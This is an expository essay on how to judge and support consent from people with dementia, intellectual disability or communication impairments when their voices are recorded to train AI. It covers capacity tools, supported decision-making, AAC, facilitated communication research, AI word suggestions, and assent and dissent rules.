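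The wrong answer "no risks for me" was close to the truth because the study carried little risk. The original question about benefit is hard for anyone to follow because it asks whether it is possible that something will not happen. But some participants insisted that they would benefit even after the researchers had explained again that they might not. They had first heard of the study from case managers they trusted at a meal-delivery charity. A trusted speech therapist's request for voice data could easily have the same effect.

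The total score can also hide a serious gap in understanding. Someone who scored zero on the questions about risks and the possibility of no benefit, but got full marks on the rest, would score 16 and pass. The UBACC's developers therefore recommend that investigators decide beforehand which questions are essential and what counts as a full answer to them. For voice recordings, the questions about who will hear them and whether the person can refuse should surely be essential.

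There are doubts about adding the UBACC answers into a total score. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items go together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for the original patients with schizophrenia but only 0.30 for Xu and colleagues' participants. The second figure is low partly because nearly everyone answered some of the questions correctly, which leaves little variation to correlate. Seaman, Terhorst and colleagues gave the UBACC to 132 people who were considering taking part in Alzheimer's research, including healthy volunteers and patients' study partners. Nearly all the items fell into a single group that reflected understanding, with no sign of separate scales for appreciation or reasoning. The UBACC is therefore best treated as a quick check of understanding.

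The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) covers all four abilities in a structured interview of about 20 minutes. It has 13 questions on understanding, three on appreciation, four on reasoning and one on choice. Interviewers adapt the questions to the study and score each answer from 0 to 2. An interviewer asking about voice recordings might test appreciation with "Do you think we asked you because this will make your own speech better?" and reasoning with "What makes yes better for you than no?" Interviewers need training, and how well they adapt the questions can affect the result.

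The MacCAT-CR has no pass mark because it is meant to inform an assessor's judgement, so someone still has to decide how much ability is enough. To link scores to a judgement of capacity, *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* used the opinions of three experts on 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's and 15 older people without it. Expert opinion is not a very firm standard, however. *Assessing capacity to consent for research in cognitively impaired older patients* describes another test, based on imaginary cases, whose results showed only fair agreement with a physician's judgement of people with dementia. The agreement disappeared when the researchers left out those with "minimal dementia", so the test, the physician or both must have been unreliable.

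Clinicians often use general tests of memory and thinking, but these are a poor substitute for assessing whether a person can make the specific decision. According to the same review, very high or low scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is marked out of 30, can identify many people who have or lack capacity, but scores between 17 and 26 are inconclusive. In one study, experts judged only about 63% of the patients who scored above 17 to be competent. For people with intellectual disability, *Opening the door to university health research* recommends asking about the purpose, risks and requirements of the specific study, because IQ does not show whether someone understands it.

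A 20-minute interview would be far too long for a request to record ten minutes of speech. *The U-ARE protocol*, from an Alzheimer's research centre in Wisconsin, describes a stepped approach that includes a brief interview based on Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities. A company collecting recordings could similarly ask everyone two or three essential questions and assess further only those whose answers raise doubts. Asking everyone would avoid singling out people with a diagnosis.

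### When the risk is high or ability changes

An assessor can wrongly accept a yes from someone who can't make the decision, or wrongly stop someone who can. The first mistake becomes worse as the request becomes riskier, which is the usual argument for requiring stronger evidence at higher risk that the person can decide. For example, a company might ask a man to record twenty set sentences that it will delete after a year, or to let it record in his kitchen for a month and publish the recordings for anyone to use. Most people would want to be much surer that he understood the second request. Experts seem to think this way too. Relias Media's *Assessment tool helps gauge consent abilities of Alzheimer's subjects* notes that, in earlier studies, experts' judgements of competence depended on the risks of the research.

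Critics find a sliding threshold odd because a man's mind doesn't get worse when the stakes go up. It also seems to allow that he could be able to refuse something but unable to agree to it. One reason for the higher threshold is that risky requests usually involve more facts to understand. The other is that an assessor needs better evidence before relying on a yes that could do serious harm. The Mental Capacity Act fits the first reason more easily than the second, since it only requires assessors to decide what is more likely than not. In any case, refusing to hand over voice recordings does the man very little harm, so a company has no good reason to test his capacity when he says no.

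A person's ability to decide can also change, for example after a new medication or as a brain injury heals. Collecting training data is almost never urgent, so a developer can wait for a better time and ask again on another day to see whether the answer is the same. *SUCCEED Africa* lets participants who regain capacity during its four-month follow-up give or withdraw consent themselves, even if a guardian agreed at the start.

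W3C suggests letting people who expect their judgement to change set limits in advance. A user with bipolar disorder might want full independence most of the time but a cap on spending during manic episodes. W3C also describes a consistent decision as one the person would make both during and outside an episode. Inconsistency is a useful warning sign when someone suddenly wants to give away all their data, but consistency can't be a strict requirement, because people without any disorder also change their minds and nobody treats their first answer as invalid.

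### The objection from disability rights

Article 12 of the UN disability convention gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them the support they need to use it, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences" and prevent undue influence. In General Comment No. 1, the UN committee interprets this as barring states from removing legal capacity on the basis of capacity tests. It wants states to replace guardianship and similar arrangements, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making.

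A strong argument for this view is that everyone else makes bad or uninformed decisions without being tested. Nobody would suggest taking away the right to sign from the healthy adults in Emanuel and colleagues' trial who misunderstood parts of the long consent form. People accept terms of service they haven't read. If only people with a diagnosis have to prove they understand, the law holds them to a standard that many others would fail.

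The anthropologists Quinn and Long, in *Consent-as-Method*, add that judging someone's capacity can itself be harmful. They argue that ethics review forces researchers, some of them disabled themselves, to treat participants as suspect from the start. Quinn also describes a case at a Montreal day centre in which a transport company needed a client's approval to change her pick-up time by half an hour. The deadline was the next day, so a staff member decided to sign her up without discussing it with her. The staff member meant well, and the client did need the transport to get to work. But once people are used to deciding for someone, they no longer think a half-hour change to her day is worth discussing with her.

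The committee's reading of Article 12 is disputed. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a legal commentary, traces the dispute to the negotiations. Many governments liked supported decision-making but wanted to keep guardianship for exceptional cases, while the alliance of disability organisations rejected guardianship entirely. The chair asked whether "100 per cent support" was just another name for deciding on someone's behalf. The alliance replied that the need for 100% support would fall to 99%, then 98%, and so on. Both sides could accept the final text because it does not mention the question. When they ratified the convention, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and five other states declared that they understood it to permit some form of substitute decision-making, guardianship or loss of legal capacity. By 2018, no state had abolished substitute decision-making entirely. People with dementia,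 who may be the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

One serious reply is that some people can't make a decision however much support they get, such as someone who is unconscious or in the last stages of dementia, so someone else will have to decide for them. If the law calls this support, it may not impose the duties, reviews and rights of appeal that apply to guardianship. The alliance's answer about 99% and 98% makes sense for someone who is learning or recovering, but dementia gets worse over time.

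Another reply is that the right to make binding agreements includes the risk of being bound by bad ones. If the law must treat everyone's signature alike, a company could hold the man with dementia to terms he never understood. Defenders of universal legal capacity can answer that the law should protect everybody from such terms, whatever their diagnosis. This seems workable for data, since legislators could ban the most dangerous uses and let anyone withdraw easily, without finding out who has dementia.

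Even if the committee is right about legal capacity, the company still needs to know whether the man understood, because the law can recognise his signature even if he did not agree to this use of his voice. The committee's view should change what happens after he fails the check. The company should explain again, offer more time or invite a supporter. If none of this works, it can leave his recordings out of the dataset without anyone declaring him incapable or handing his decisions to a relative. But he then loses the chance to contribute, so the company should not exclude him merely because support is inconvenient.

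### Supported decision-making, step by step

In supported decision-making, a person chooses one or more supporters to help with certain decisions but still makes those decisions. Supporters may gather and explain information, talk through the options or help tell others the decision. *From Decision Supporter to Informed Surrogate* (Harrison and Trombetta, 2026) reports that 39 US states and the District of Columbia recognise the practice in some form, but none has provisions for using it in clinical research. The paper proposes four steps for people with dementia: choosing a supporter early, including research among the topics for support, specifying acceptable kinds of study, and putting this into a formal agreement.

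The first step is to choose a supporter. Harrison and Trombetta want doctors to raise this after confirming a dementia diagnosis, while the patient can still judge whom to trust. They are more cautious about raising it with people who have mild cognitive impairment, since many of them never develop dementia. A good supporter knows the person's values, expects to stay involved, is likely to keep their own mental capacity and has no obvious conflict of interest. For voice recordings, the last condition should rule out anyone the company pays for each new speaker.

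Choosing a supporter is often easier than making the decision the supporter will help with, so someone who struggles with decisions may still be able to choose one. A woman who can't compare two data licences may know that her friend Maria listens to her and that her brother doesn't.

The person and the supporter then agree on topics and limits. Someone may want help with money from one friend and help with housing from another, or no help with some things. W3C gives the example of a user who wants support with grocery shopping but wants to keep cigarette purchases private. In Harrison and Trombetta's model, people with dementia say which kinds of research they would accept, such as drug trials or brain scans, how much risk they would take, and whether they want to refuse all research. They can't name particular studies because nobody knows which ones will be running in five years. An agreement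 about data could work the same way: "Yes to helping computers understand speech. No to computers that talk like me. Ask me again about anything else."

Websites can offer these limits as settings. W3C describes a helper who can view an account and get alerts about high-risk activity but can't change anything. Other users might want a helper who only gives advice, who can cancel a decision, or who must approve a decision before the website acts on it. The last two go beyond support in the strict sense, because the helper can stop the user from doing something. The user may want this, much as some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. But if she can't change the setting back, the helper is more like a guardian.

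When a request arrives, the supporter goes through the options with the person one point at a time, giving examples and asking what he thinks before offering an opinion. W3C recommends tables for people who can't hold several facts in mind at once, and gives the example of comparing two hotels by price, breakfast and cancellation. For voice recordings, a sheet with the headings "If I say yes" and "If I say no" would be enough. The supporter should also give him some quiet time to think.

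The last step is to record the choice. Under guardianship, a guardian signs or reviews the documents, while under supported decision-making the person signs them. It would be sensible to also record the person's own words, who was in the room and what help the person had, because a signature alone doesn't show these things if someone later questions the choice. The broader support agreement should be in writing too, so that doctors or companies can see the supporter's role.

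Harrison and Trombetta add a stage in which the supporter becomes the person's surrogate once he can no longer decide even with help. By then the supporter may have spent years discussing his wishes with him, whereas a relative whom the law appoints by default may never have asked him about research. Their agreement would include a presumption against enrolling him in any study that doesn't match what he said. This makes his choice of supporter more important, because the supporter may later decide for him.

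### Whether a supporter can do part of someone's thinking

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that a supporter can work like a prosthesis. A woman with an artificial leg still does her own walking. Thinking often depends on outside help too. Someone with a poor memory who checks a notebook for her appointments still plans her own week. Silvers and Francis see no reason why another person couldn't help in a similar way, by remembering, putting things into words or working out which option suits the person being supported. If the supporter starts from that person's preferences and responds to her reactions, the decision is hers, even though she couldn't have reached it alone.

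Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability enjoys helping at her day centre but gets upset when people imitate her. A company asks to record her voice, and her supporter reminds her of both facts. He explains that the company will use the recordings to teach a computer to understand people like her, and has promised not to make it talk like her. She thinks about this and says yes. Her supporter did most of the remembering and comparing, but the reasons are her own, and she would probably have said no if the company had wanted to copy her voice.

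The comparison also accounts for how people without impairments rely on others when they decide. Couples choose houses together, and patients ask a friend who is a nurse for advice, but nobody thinks their decisions belong to someone else for that reason. A theory that required people to think alone would disqualify almost everyone from making their own decisions.

Unlike a notebook or an artificial leg, a supporter may have strong views about what the person should do, be tired, or want the gift card that the company offers. To tell whose decision it is, one can imagine a different supporter who is equally patient and knows her equally well. If her answer would probably change with the supporter, it depends too much on him. It also helps to know whether she ever rejects his suggestions and whether she gives the same answer when he is out of the room.

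These tests work less well when the supporter does nearly all the thinking. Silvers and Francis believe the decision can still belong to the person if the supporter carries out her thinking and does not substitute his own ideas. This may be possible for someone who shows clear likes and dislikes and whose supporter has known her for years. But if she has never shown any reaction relevant to voice recordings, the supporter has no basis for working out what she would decide. His guess may be kind and reasonable, but it is hard to see how it would be her decision.

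Undue influence can be difficult to recognise because ordinary influence is part of good support. A daughter who says "I'd do it, Mum" is giving her opinion, but a care worker who sighs and mentions how busy she will be tomorrow gives the person a reason to be afraid of saying no. Quinn and Long cite research suggesting that years of supported decision-making can wear down a person's resolve and self-confidence. Mental Capacity Law and Policy raises a similar concern about assisted dying, where helping someone become able to decide could turn into helping them decide to end their life. The stakes are far lower with voice recordings, but a supporter has begun to persuade if they explain the benefits for a fifth time to someone who has looked doubtful four times.

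W3C warns websites not to assume that helpers are honest. In its example, an elderly man buys perfume for his aide, which could be a sign of pressure or just a present. The draft suggests checking regularly that the user still wants the helper, and messaging the user when a transaction goes through or is blocked. If a website can't provide such checks, W3C thinks it may be better not to offer the feature. The messages won't help much if the helper also reads the user's email, so a website would need a way to reach the user alone.

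The law protects people who use decision-making support unevenly. In Texas, anyone who knows of a supported decision-making agreement and has reason to believe that the supported person is being abused or neglected must report the abuse or neglect. North Dakota protects supporters from negligence claims by the people they support. This may make friends and relatives more willing to help, but it leaves the supported person with little remedy against a careless supporter. Ireland has a formal role for co-decision-makers, who must go along with the person's wishes unless they can reasonably foresee serious harm. This provides a clear rule for disagreements, but it also lets the co-decision-maker veto risks that other adults may take freely.

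### What the outcome evidence shows

McCormack and colleagues tested a digital support tool in a randomised trial with 89 people aged 12 to 40 who had fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. They all considered joining a hypothetical drug trial. In the tool group, a character on a tablet explained the drug trial, and participants sorted reasons for and against joining. In the comparison group, a researcher talked through the main points of a paper form. Both groups then answered questions adapted from the MacCAT-CR. Anyone who got an understanding question wrong could review the information and try again for half marks.

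Overall, the tool made no significant difference to understanding (the average score was 74.4% with it and 75.1% without it), appreciation, reasoning or the decision to join. Among the 66 participants with an IQ of at least 52, the average understanding score was 86.3% with the tool and 80.8% without it. This difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for IQ, memory and other factors, so the finding needs repeating. The tool seemed to help this group with concrete facts. All of those who used it knew at the first attempt why the doctors were doing the study, compared with 81% of those who didn't. But about 62% could say why some people would get a fake pill, whether or not they had used the tool. If the same pattern holds for AI, a tablet might help someone remember that a company will record her voice without helping her understand what it means for software to learn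 from it.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and someone explained the study to the comparison group, which is already a form of support. The trial tested a single session with a tablet. A supporter whom the person has chosen and known for years might do much better, or might have much more influence over the answer.

Evidence about supported decision-making is scarce. Early findings suggest that people with supported decision-making agreements feel happier and more confident, but they don't show whether the decisions reflect what those people want or how often supporters abuse their position. Harrison and Trombetta found little good research on its use in dementia, and they leave open whether support helps someone take part in decisions about research for longer. A useful study would have people discuss the same request with two different supporters on different days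 and record how often their answers changed.

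## Communicating a yes or no through a device or another person

A supporter may help a woman decide whether a company can record her, but the company still has to find out what she decided. If she speaks little or not at all, she may answer with a nod, a picture, an eye tracker or the help of someone who knows her. These are all forms of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which supplements or replaces speech. Misreading her answer could do more harm here than when she is ordering a drink, because the company could take a refusal as consent.

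### Answering without speech

The simplest forms of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) need no equipment. A person can nod, sign, or look up for yes and down for no. Friends can read these signals, but a stranger may need an interpreter. In *Mixed Messages*, a philosophical study of communication through devices and helpers, Stock (2011) warns that an interpreter's attitudes can skew a message and that the interpreter learns private information. A researcher can avoid some of these problems by asking the person to demonstrate their yes and no before explaining the project.

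Pointing at a card marked "yes", "no" and "not sure" is easy for a stranger to understand. Some people favour one side of a card, so the researcher should swap the positions between questions. Someone who can't point may look at one corner of a transparent board, or use an eye-tracking camera that selects whatever she looks at for long enough. But people also look at words to read them, so the device should require a second signal before counting a long look at "yes" as an answer. Someone who uses a switch waits while the device highlights each option in turn, then presses a button, blinks or puffs into a tube to select the highlighted one. If she is a little slow, she selects the wrong option.

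A symbol board limits its user to the symbols on it. A board from a day centre may have plenty of pictures for food but none for "share", "delete" or "I've changed my mind". Someone who knows how the person uses the board should help them add these symbols before the conversation about consent starts.

Typing lets a person set conditions, but it can be very slow. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives a speed of 2 words per minute for some text-based systems, compared with over 150 for speech. At that speed, "You can use my voice to train it but not copy it" takes six minutes to type, while "yes" takes half a minute. A researcher who waits only half a minute will probably get a yes without the condition. The researcher should also bring a paper card, because more than 40% of the speech devices in a study that Stock cites needed repairs in their first year.

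### Sorting pictures with Talking Mats

Talking Mats is a picture-sorting method from the University of Stirling. The interviewer puts a scale, such as happy, unsure and unhappy faces, along the top of a textured mat and offers one picture at a time. The person places each picture under the face that matches their feelings about it. According to *Canadian Occupational Performance Measure Supported by Talking Mats*, interviewers ask open questions to keep their own views out of the answers, then encourage the person to look back over the mat and change or confirm where they put the pictures.

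For voice recordings, the pictures could show a microphone, strangers listening, a computer learning to understand speech and a computer talking in the person's voice. A man who nods at every question might still put the last picture under the unhappy face. This doesn't settle whether he consents, but the company could drop the part he dislikes and ask him about the rest.

*The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability* (Murphy and Cameron, 2008) compared the mats with the usual communication methods of 48 people and found that interviewers and participants understood each other better with the mats. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a review of research on moderate to severe dementia, also reports better communication with the mats than with other methods. However, *Appraising the quality of tools used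 to record patient-reported outcomes* notes that Talking Mats has no fixed content and no psychometric evaluation with a specific population. It is therefore hard to say how consistently someone would place the same picture about data use if asked again.

Much of this research concerns daily life and care, and less of it covers consent. Cameron and Murphy (2007), in *Obtaining consent to participate in research*, note that consent is especially difficult to obtain when a study includes people of all ability levels. A grant summary from Ireland's Health Research Board, *Exploring and supporting communication about research participation and consent*, describes a lack of research on how to discuss studies with adults who rely on context and routine instead of easy-read information. The funded project will observe only two or three such adults.

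### Consent methods for aphasia

People with aphasia sometimes say "yes" when they mean "no". They may look annoyed at the mistake or not notice it. Speech therapists therefore combine speech with writing, pictures, objects and gestures, in a set of techniques called supported conversation. The therapist says one short sentence, writes down the key word, and points to a drawing or object. To get an answer, she writes out the choices and asks the person to point. She then says back what she thinks the person meant, with a thumbs up or down, and checks whether the person's word, gesture and facial expression agree.

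The British speech therapists Mark Jayes and Rebecca Palmer designed the Consent Support Tool for people with aphasia. It starts with a short language screening, which helps a researcher choose between ordinary written information and simpler formats with pictures and spoken support. The researcher still has to check whether the person understood and what they decided.

Picture sorting may also help. *The ICF as a common language for rehabilitation goal-setting* found that Talking Mats, a picture-sorting tool, let people with acquired communication disorders state priorities they would have struggled to give in an ordinary interview. The study treats the overlap between patients' and professionals' priorities as a sign of reliability, but this is weak evidence because a method that nudged patients towards the professionals' views would produce the same overlap.

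### Checking that yes means yes

The usual way to check someone's yes and no is to ask questions with known answers, such as "Is your name Maria?" or "Are we in a hospital?" Someone who guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of getting each yes-or-no question right. For *n* independent questions, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three questions, 1 in 32 for five and 1 in 1,024 for ten. If the researcher allows up to one mistake in ten, 11 of the 1,024 possible answer patterns pass, so a guesser has about a 1% chance of passing. If the researcher allows up to two, 56 patterns pass and the chance is about 5%.

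These figures apply only to someone who answers at random. A person who says yes to everything will get a perfect score if every correct answer is yes, so half the correct answers should be no, in an unpredictable order. A score of zero out of ten is as unlikely by chance as a perfect score, and it suggests that the person has swapped yes and no or that the researcher is misreading the signals.

The researcher can check whether someone is saying yes out of habit by asking the consent question itself in two opposite ways, such as "Can we keep your recordings?" and later "Should we delete your recordings?" Someone who says yes to both is agreeing out of habit or is confused. "Delete" works better than "not keep" because many people find negatives hard to follow.

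Asking two versions of a question also catches selection errors. Suppose a woman knows what she wants but her eye tracker selects the wrong answer one time in ten. If she answers both versions, and the errors are independent, both answers will be wrong only 1% of the time. They will conflict 18% of the time, and the researcher will then know to ask again.

Asking again on another day can show that the first answer depended on tiredness, mood or a badly adjusted device, though a different answer may also mean that the person has changed their mind. Someone who is guessing will repeat the first answer half the time, and someone who always agrees will repeat it every time, so repetition is useful mainly when the question is also reworded so that yes and no swap meanings.

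Passing these checks shows that someone can reliably answer easy questions. She may still not understand what it means to train software on her voice, so the checks can't replace an assessment of her capacity to decide. They also don't show that she feels free to refuse. Failing doesn't prove that she can't answer. An adult may find it insulting to be asked whether a cup is a cup and give silly answers, so the researcher should explain why he is asking.

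A helper who holds her arm or letter board also knows that a cup is a cup, so correct answers may come from the helper.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication (FC), a facilitator steadies the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing or pointing at letters. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, at first for people with cerebral palsy, and its use later spread to people with autism or intellectual disability. Many people who had hardly spoken began to produce fluent sentences. Defenders describe the physical help as temporary support on the way to independent typing, as *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* does.

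To find out who writes the messages, researchers show the disabled person something that the facilitator can't see. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, did this with all 11 children who used FC in two schools in a Finnish city. The children had used it for one to three years, and staff considered six of them to have normal or superior intelligence because of what they typed. The schools chose the facilitators they thought most successful.

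| Task | What the facilitator had seen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The same object | 93% and 83% in two rounds |
| Name an object | Nothing | 2% |
| Name a picture | Different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describe a picture | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Copy a word | The same word | 18 of 28 |
| Copy a word | A different word | 2 of 72 |

Altogether, the children got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator knew the answer and 3 of 190 when the facilitator did not. In one task, the children saw a sleeping rabbit and the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". Four of the answers mentioned a girl, and none mentioned a rabbit. When the facilitators kept their eyes closed, no child could type their own name. The researcher then secretly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back, and the others kept typing on the blank side.

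Supporters of facilitated communication (FC) say that tests make people anxious and that autistic people have trouble finding exact words. Saloviita and colleagues tried to allow for this by using familiar rooms, a speech therapist the children knew and a marking scheme that accepted approximate answers. Anxiety can't explain why the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials where the child had seen a different one. Two of the children could write without help, and FC made their answers worse. One wrote "teddy eats honey" on her own but typed nonsense with a facilitator.

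The facilitators probably influenced the answers without knowing it. People can guide another person's hand with small movements they don't notice making, and facilitators are often surprised by the results of authorship tests. Schlosser and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitated communication and authorship*, reviewed the experiments and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found 18 later papers, none of which tested authorship.

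In newer methods such as the "rapid prompting method" and "spelling to communicate", the helper holds up a letter board and gives verbal prompts or gestures without touching the person. A 2026 review found 5,856 studies that mentioned these methods but no adequate test of whether the person or the helper was choosing the words, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the review excluded other evidence, such as eye-tracking. Eye movements might show that someone is looking for letters, but asking the person about something the helper hasn't seen would test authorship more directly. David Amaral, a professor of psychiatry at the University of California, Davis, thinks some people may benefit from the methods and wants tests large enough to identify them.

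Stock makes the best case for trying FC. Some people who began with a facilitator now type independently, although they might have learned to do so anyway. She thinks a trial is acceptable if everyone involved knows about the evidence and treats the messages as tentative. But she also notes that facilitators learn to ignore statements made without their help. If someone says "no" while typing "yes", the facilitator accepts the "yes", which is the wrong way to decide whether that person consents.

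*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of facilitated communication (FC), describes a 1993 study of 12 people with autism in New York State. The researchers asked them for consent through facilitated typing, and the typed answer was yes for all 12. Because nobody had yet verified the method, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee. In 180 trials, no participant clearly named a picture that only they had seen. The typed agreement most likely came from the nine facilitators, who hoped the study would prove them right, and the participants had probably never consented.

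### Words suggested by a language model

An AAC device can also supply words that its user did not type. Older systems predict the next letter or word. Language models can finish a sentence or expand a few keywords into a full message, and they can draw on earlier messages or the surrounding conversation to do so. Frisch and colleagues think tired users may accept more of these long suggestions, which save effort when accurate but add work when they need correcting.

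In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on the lead author, who has used AAC for over a decade. For seven months he saved what he typed in face-to-face conversations, and the team trained a model on most of the 19,764 messages. He then used the model for three months. Whenever he pressed the space bar, it suggested a continuation in grey text, and he could tap to accept all or part of it.

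He averaged 41.7 words per minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, a gain of about a third. But his speed varied greatly, and he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, often when he was explaining his research. Because he chose when to accept them, the comparison doesn't show how much the model would speed up an ordinary conversation. He also types on a full keyboard and has no cognitive impairment. A slower typist might save much more time but find it harder to check the suggestions.

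He generally felt in control of his voice, rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. Even so, he once accepted the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which was accurate but not what he had first intended to say. People reading his screen sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it, and a friend said he always wondered whether he was talking to the user or the AI. The team had removed swearing and other material he didn't want the model to imitate. A similar filter might make a model worse at suggesting a blunt refusal, though the team did not test this.

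Time pressure makes authorship harder to protect. In a 2025 experiment with humorous comments, some AAC users gave up some control over their words to get a joke in on time. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this trade-off and cites evidence that AI writing assistance can change a text's meaning as well as its style. Weinberg also found that a company's software update changed the synthetic voice he had carefully designed. An update between two consent conversations could likewise change the answers a device suggests.

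### AI suggestions in a consent conversation

A language model, like a facilitator, can produce a fluent answer that hides how little the user contributed. Suppose a woman types "voice ok no copy", meaning that the company may use her voice but not imitate it. The model might expand this to "You can use my voice, and I don't need a copy." The company would then receive her permission without her only condition.

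The comparison with facilitated communication (FC) fails when the user can read a language model's suggestion and reject it by herself. In FC, she can correct a message only with help from the person who may have written it, whereas she can ignore the model's grey text or turn suggestions off, and other people can see whether she still gives the same answer. It is also normal to consent in someone else's words, as everyone who signs a standard form does, but she has to choose for herself whether to accept them.

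The chance to correct an AI's suggested wording is a weaker safeguard for someone who can't read the suggestion or who finds corrections exhausting. At 2 words per minute, replacing a six-word suggestion takes three minutes. She may still need AI help to ask questions or explain a condition of her consent, so banning it would be unfair. A better rule is to allow suggestions during the discussion but turn them off for the final answer. She could then choose between "yes", "no", "not sure" and "ask me later", each of which should take the same effort to select. If a model helped to word a condition, someone should read it back in simple language and ask her to confirm it with her own yes or no.

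The company that wants her data should not supply or adjust the model that suggests her answers. With her permission, the device could keep a record of which words she typed and which suggestions she accepted, in case someone later disputes what she agreed to. The researcher should look away from the screen until she has finished. He could also send his questions a day ahead, so she can write her answers without anyone waiting.

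## Agreement and refusal by people who lack legal capacity to consent

A woman may reliably choose "yes" on her device without understanding what she is agreeing to. If support doesn't help her understand, her answer won't count as legal consent in many countries, and a proxy may have to decide or advise instead. Researchers call a sign of agreement from someone in her position "assent" and a sign of refusal "dissent." Both still matter, but the rules differ considerably on how much weight each carries.

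### When a yes is required and when a no is final

Suppose researchers want to record a man with advanced dementia talking about his childhood, and his daughter is in favour. He might smile and start talking, sit in silence, or push the microphone away. A strict rule would let them record only if he smiled and started talking, which would exclude people who show very little of what they feel. A looser rule would let them record unless he pushed the microphone away. That would include those people, along with people who are sleepy, frightened or have long since given up objecting.

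The US federal regulation *§ 46.402 Definitions* (eCFR) defines a child's assent to research as "affirmative agreement" and adds that a mere failure to object doesn't count. An ethics board can waive assent if the children are too young or too ill to be consulted sensibly, or if the study offers an important health benefit that they can't get outside it. In the second case, a parent's permission can override the child's refusal.

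Under the federal rules, a legally authorised representative consents for an adult who lacks capacity, and the review board must add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making. The rules don't require the adult's assent or make a refusal final, though many boards ask for assent anyway. California law allows a surrogate to consent to a medical experiment without the person's assent, but not if the person expresses dissent or resistance.

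The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales is similar but more detailed. Researchers must ask someone who knows the man, usually a relative or friend, whether he should take part and what he would have wanted. If that person says he would have refused, they must leave him out. They don't need a positive sign from him, but they may not do anything he appears to object to, even if the relative is in favour, unless they are protecting him from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. If he shows in any way that he wants to leave the study, they must withdraw him without delay, although they can continue a treatment if stopping it would put his health at significant risk. They must also respect an earlier refusal. If he once wrote that nobody was to record him and never took it back, they can't record him now, even if he enjoys the company.

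| | Children, US federal rules | Adults without capacity, US federal rules | Adults without capacity, Mental Capacity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else is involved | Parents give permission | A representative consents | A relative, friend or other proxy advises |
| Is a positive sign required? | Usually | No | No |
| Does a refusal bind? | Usually, unless the study offers an important health benefit | The rules don't say so | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

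The exceptions barely apply to recording a voice for AI. The recording brings the man no treatment, so there is no benefit to weigh against his refusal and little reason to go ahead if he is merely silent. A developer should therefore wait for a positive sign, as US researchers do with children, and treat any refusal as final. This will leave people who show almost no reaction out of the data, which is a real loss. However, the law may not require any of this. The US rules mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and a company could say that its recordings for a product are not research.

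### Consent as a continuing process in dementia research

A man with dementia may agree to take part in a study and forget within half an hour that anyone asked him, so many dementia researchers keep checking that he still agrees. Jan Dewing, a British nursing researcher, described a widely used method for this in 2007, called "process consent". The researcher first learns from the man, his family and his care staff how he usually looks when he is content, bored or upset. The researcher then works out how much of the study he can understand, asks for his agreement in whatever form he can give it, and asks again at every visit. While he takes part, the researcher watches for signs that he has changed his mind. Afterwards, the researcher makes sure that he isn't unsettled and tells staff if he needs support.

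In a recording session, a participant might show agreement by leaning towards the researcher, answering at length or picking up a photograph she has brought. If he turns away, plucks at the microphone or keeps asking when his wife is coming, he may want to stop, but he may also be cold or need the toilet. The researcher should pause, deal with whatever might be wrong and offer to carry on. If he hesitates again, she should end the session for the day. Because she wants the recording, it helps if someone else in the room can also end the session.

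After stopping, she still has to decide what to do with the twenty minutes she has already recorded. He has shown that he didn't want to go on, but he may have no view about a file he doesn't know exists. Deleting it is the safer way to respect his refusal.

### The Supreme Court on consent to confinement

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court had to decide what legal weight to give such signs of contentment. The case concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to deprive people of their liberty only under a legal procedure and with a right to go to court. Adults in care are deprived of their liberty if they are confined to a restricted space for a material time (the objective element), they haven't validly consented (the subjective element), and the state bears some responsibility.

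In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the same court had adopted an "acid test" under which someone is confined if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers took the decision to mean that people who lack capacity to decide about their care can't validly consent to confinement either. A contented resident therefore got the same safeguards as one who kept trying to leave, including independent assessors, a representative and a route to court. According to Walker's *Rule of law* (2026), England had 13,000 cases in 2013–14, just before the decision, and 364,900 applications in 2024–25.

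Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code under which people who lack capacity to decide on their care could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether this was lawful. On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices unanimously held that it was and overruled *Cheshire West*. Such a person may give valid consent if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to "know and communicate whether they are happy or unhappy with them". If there is serious doubt about their attitude, nobody should infer consent.

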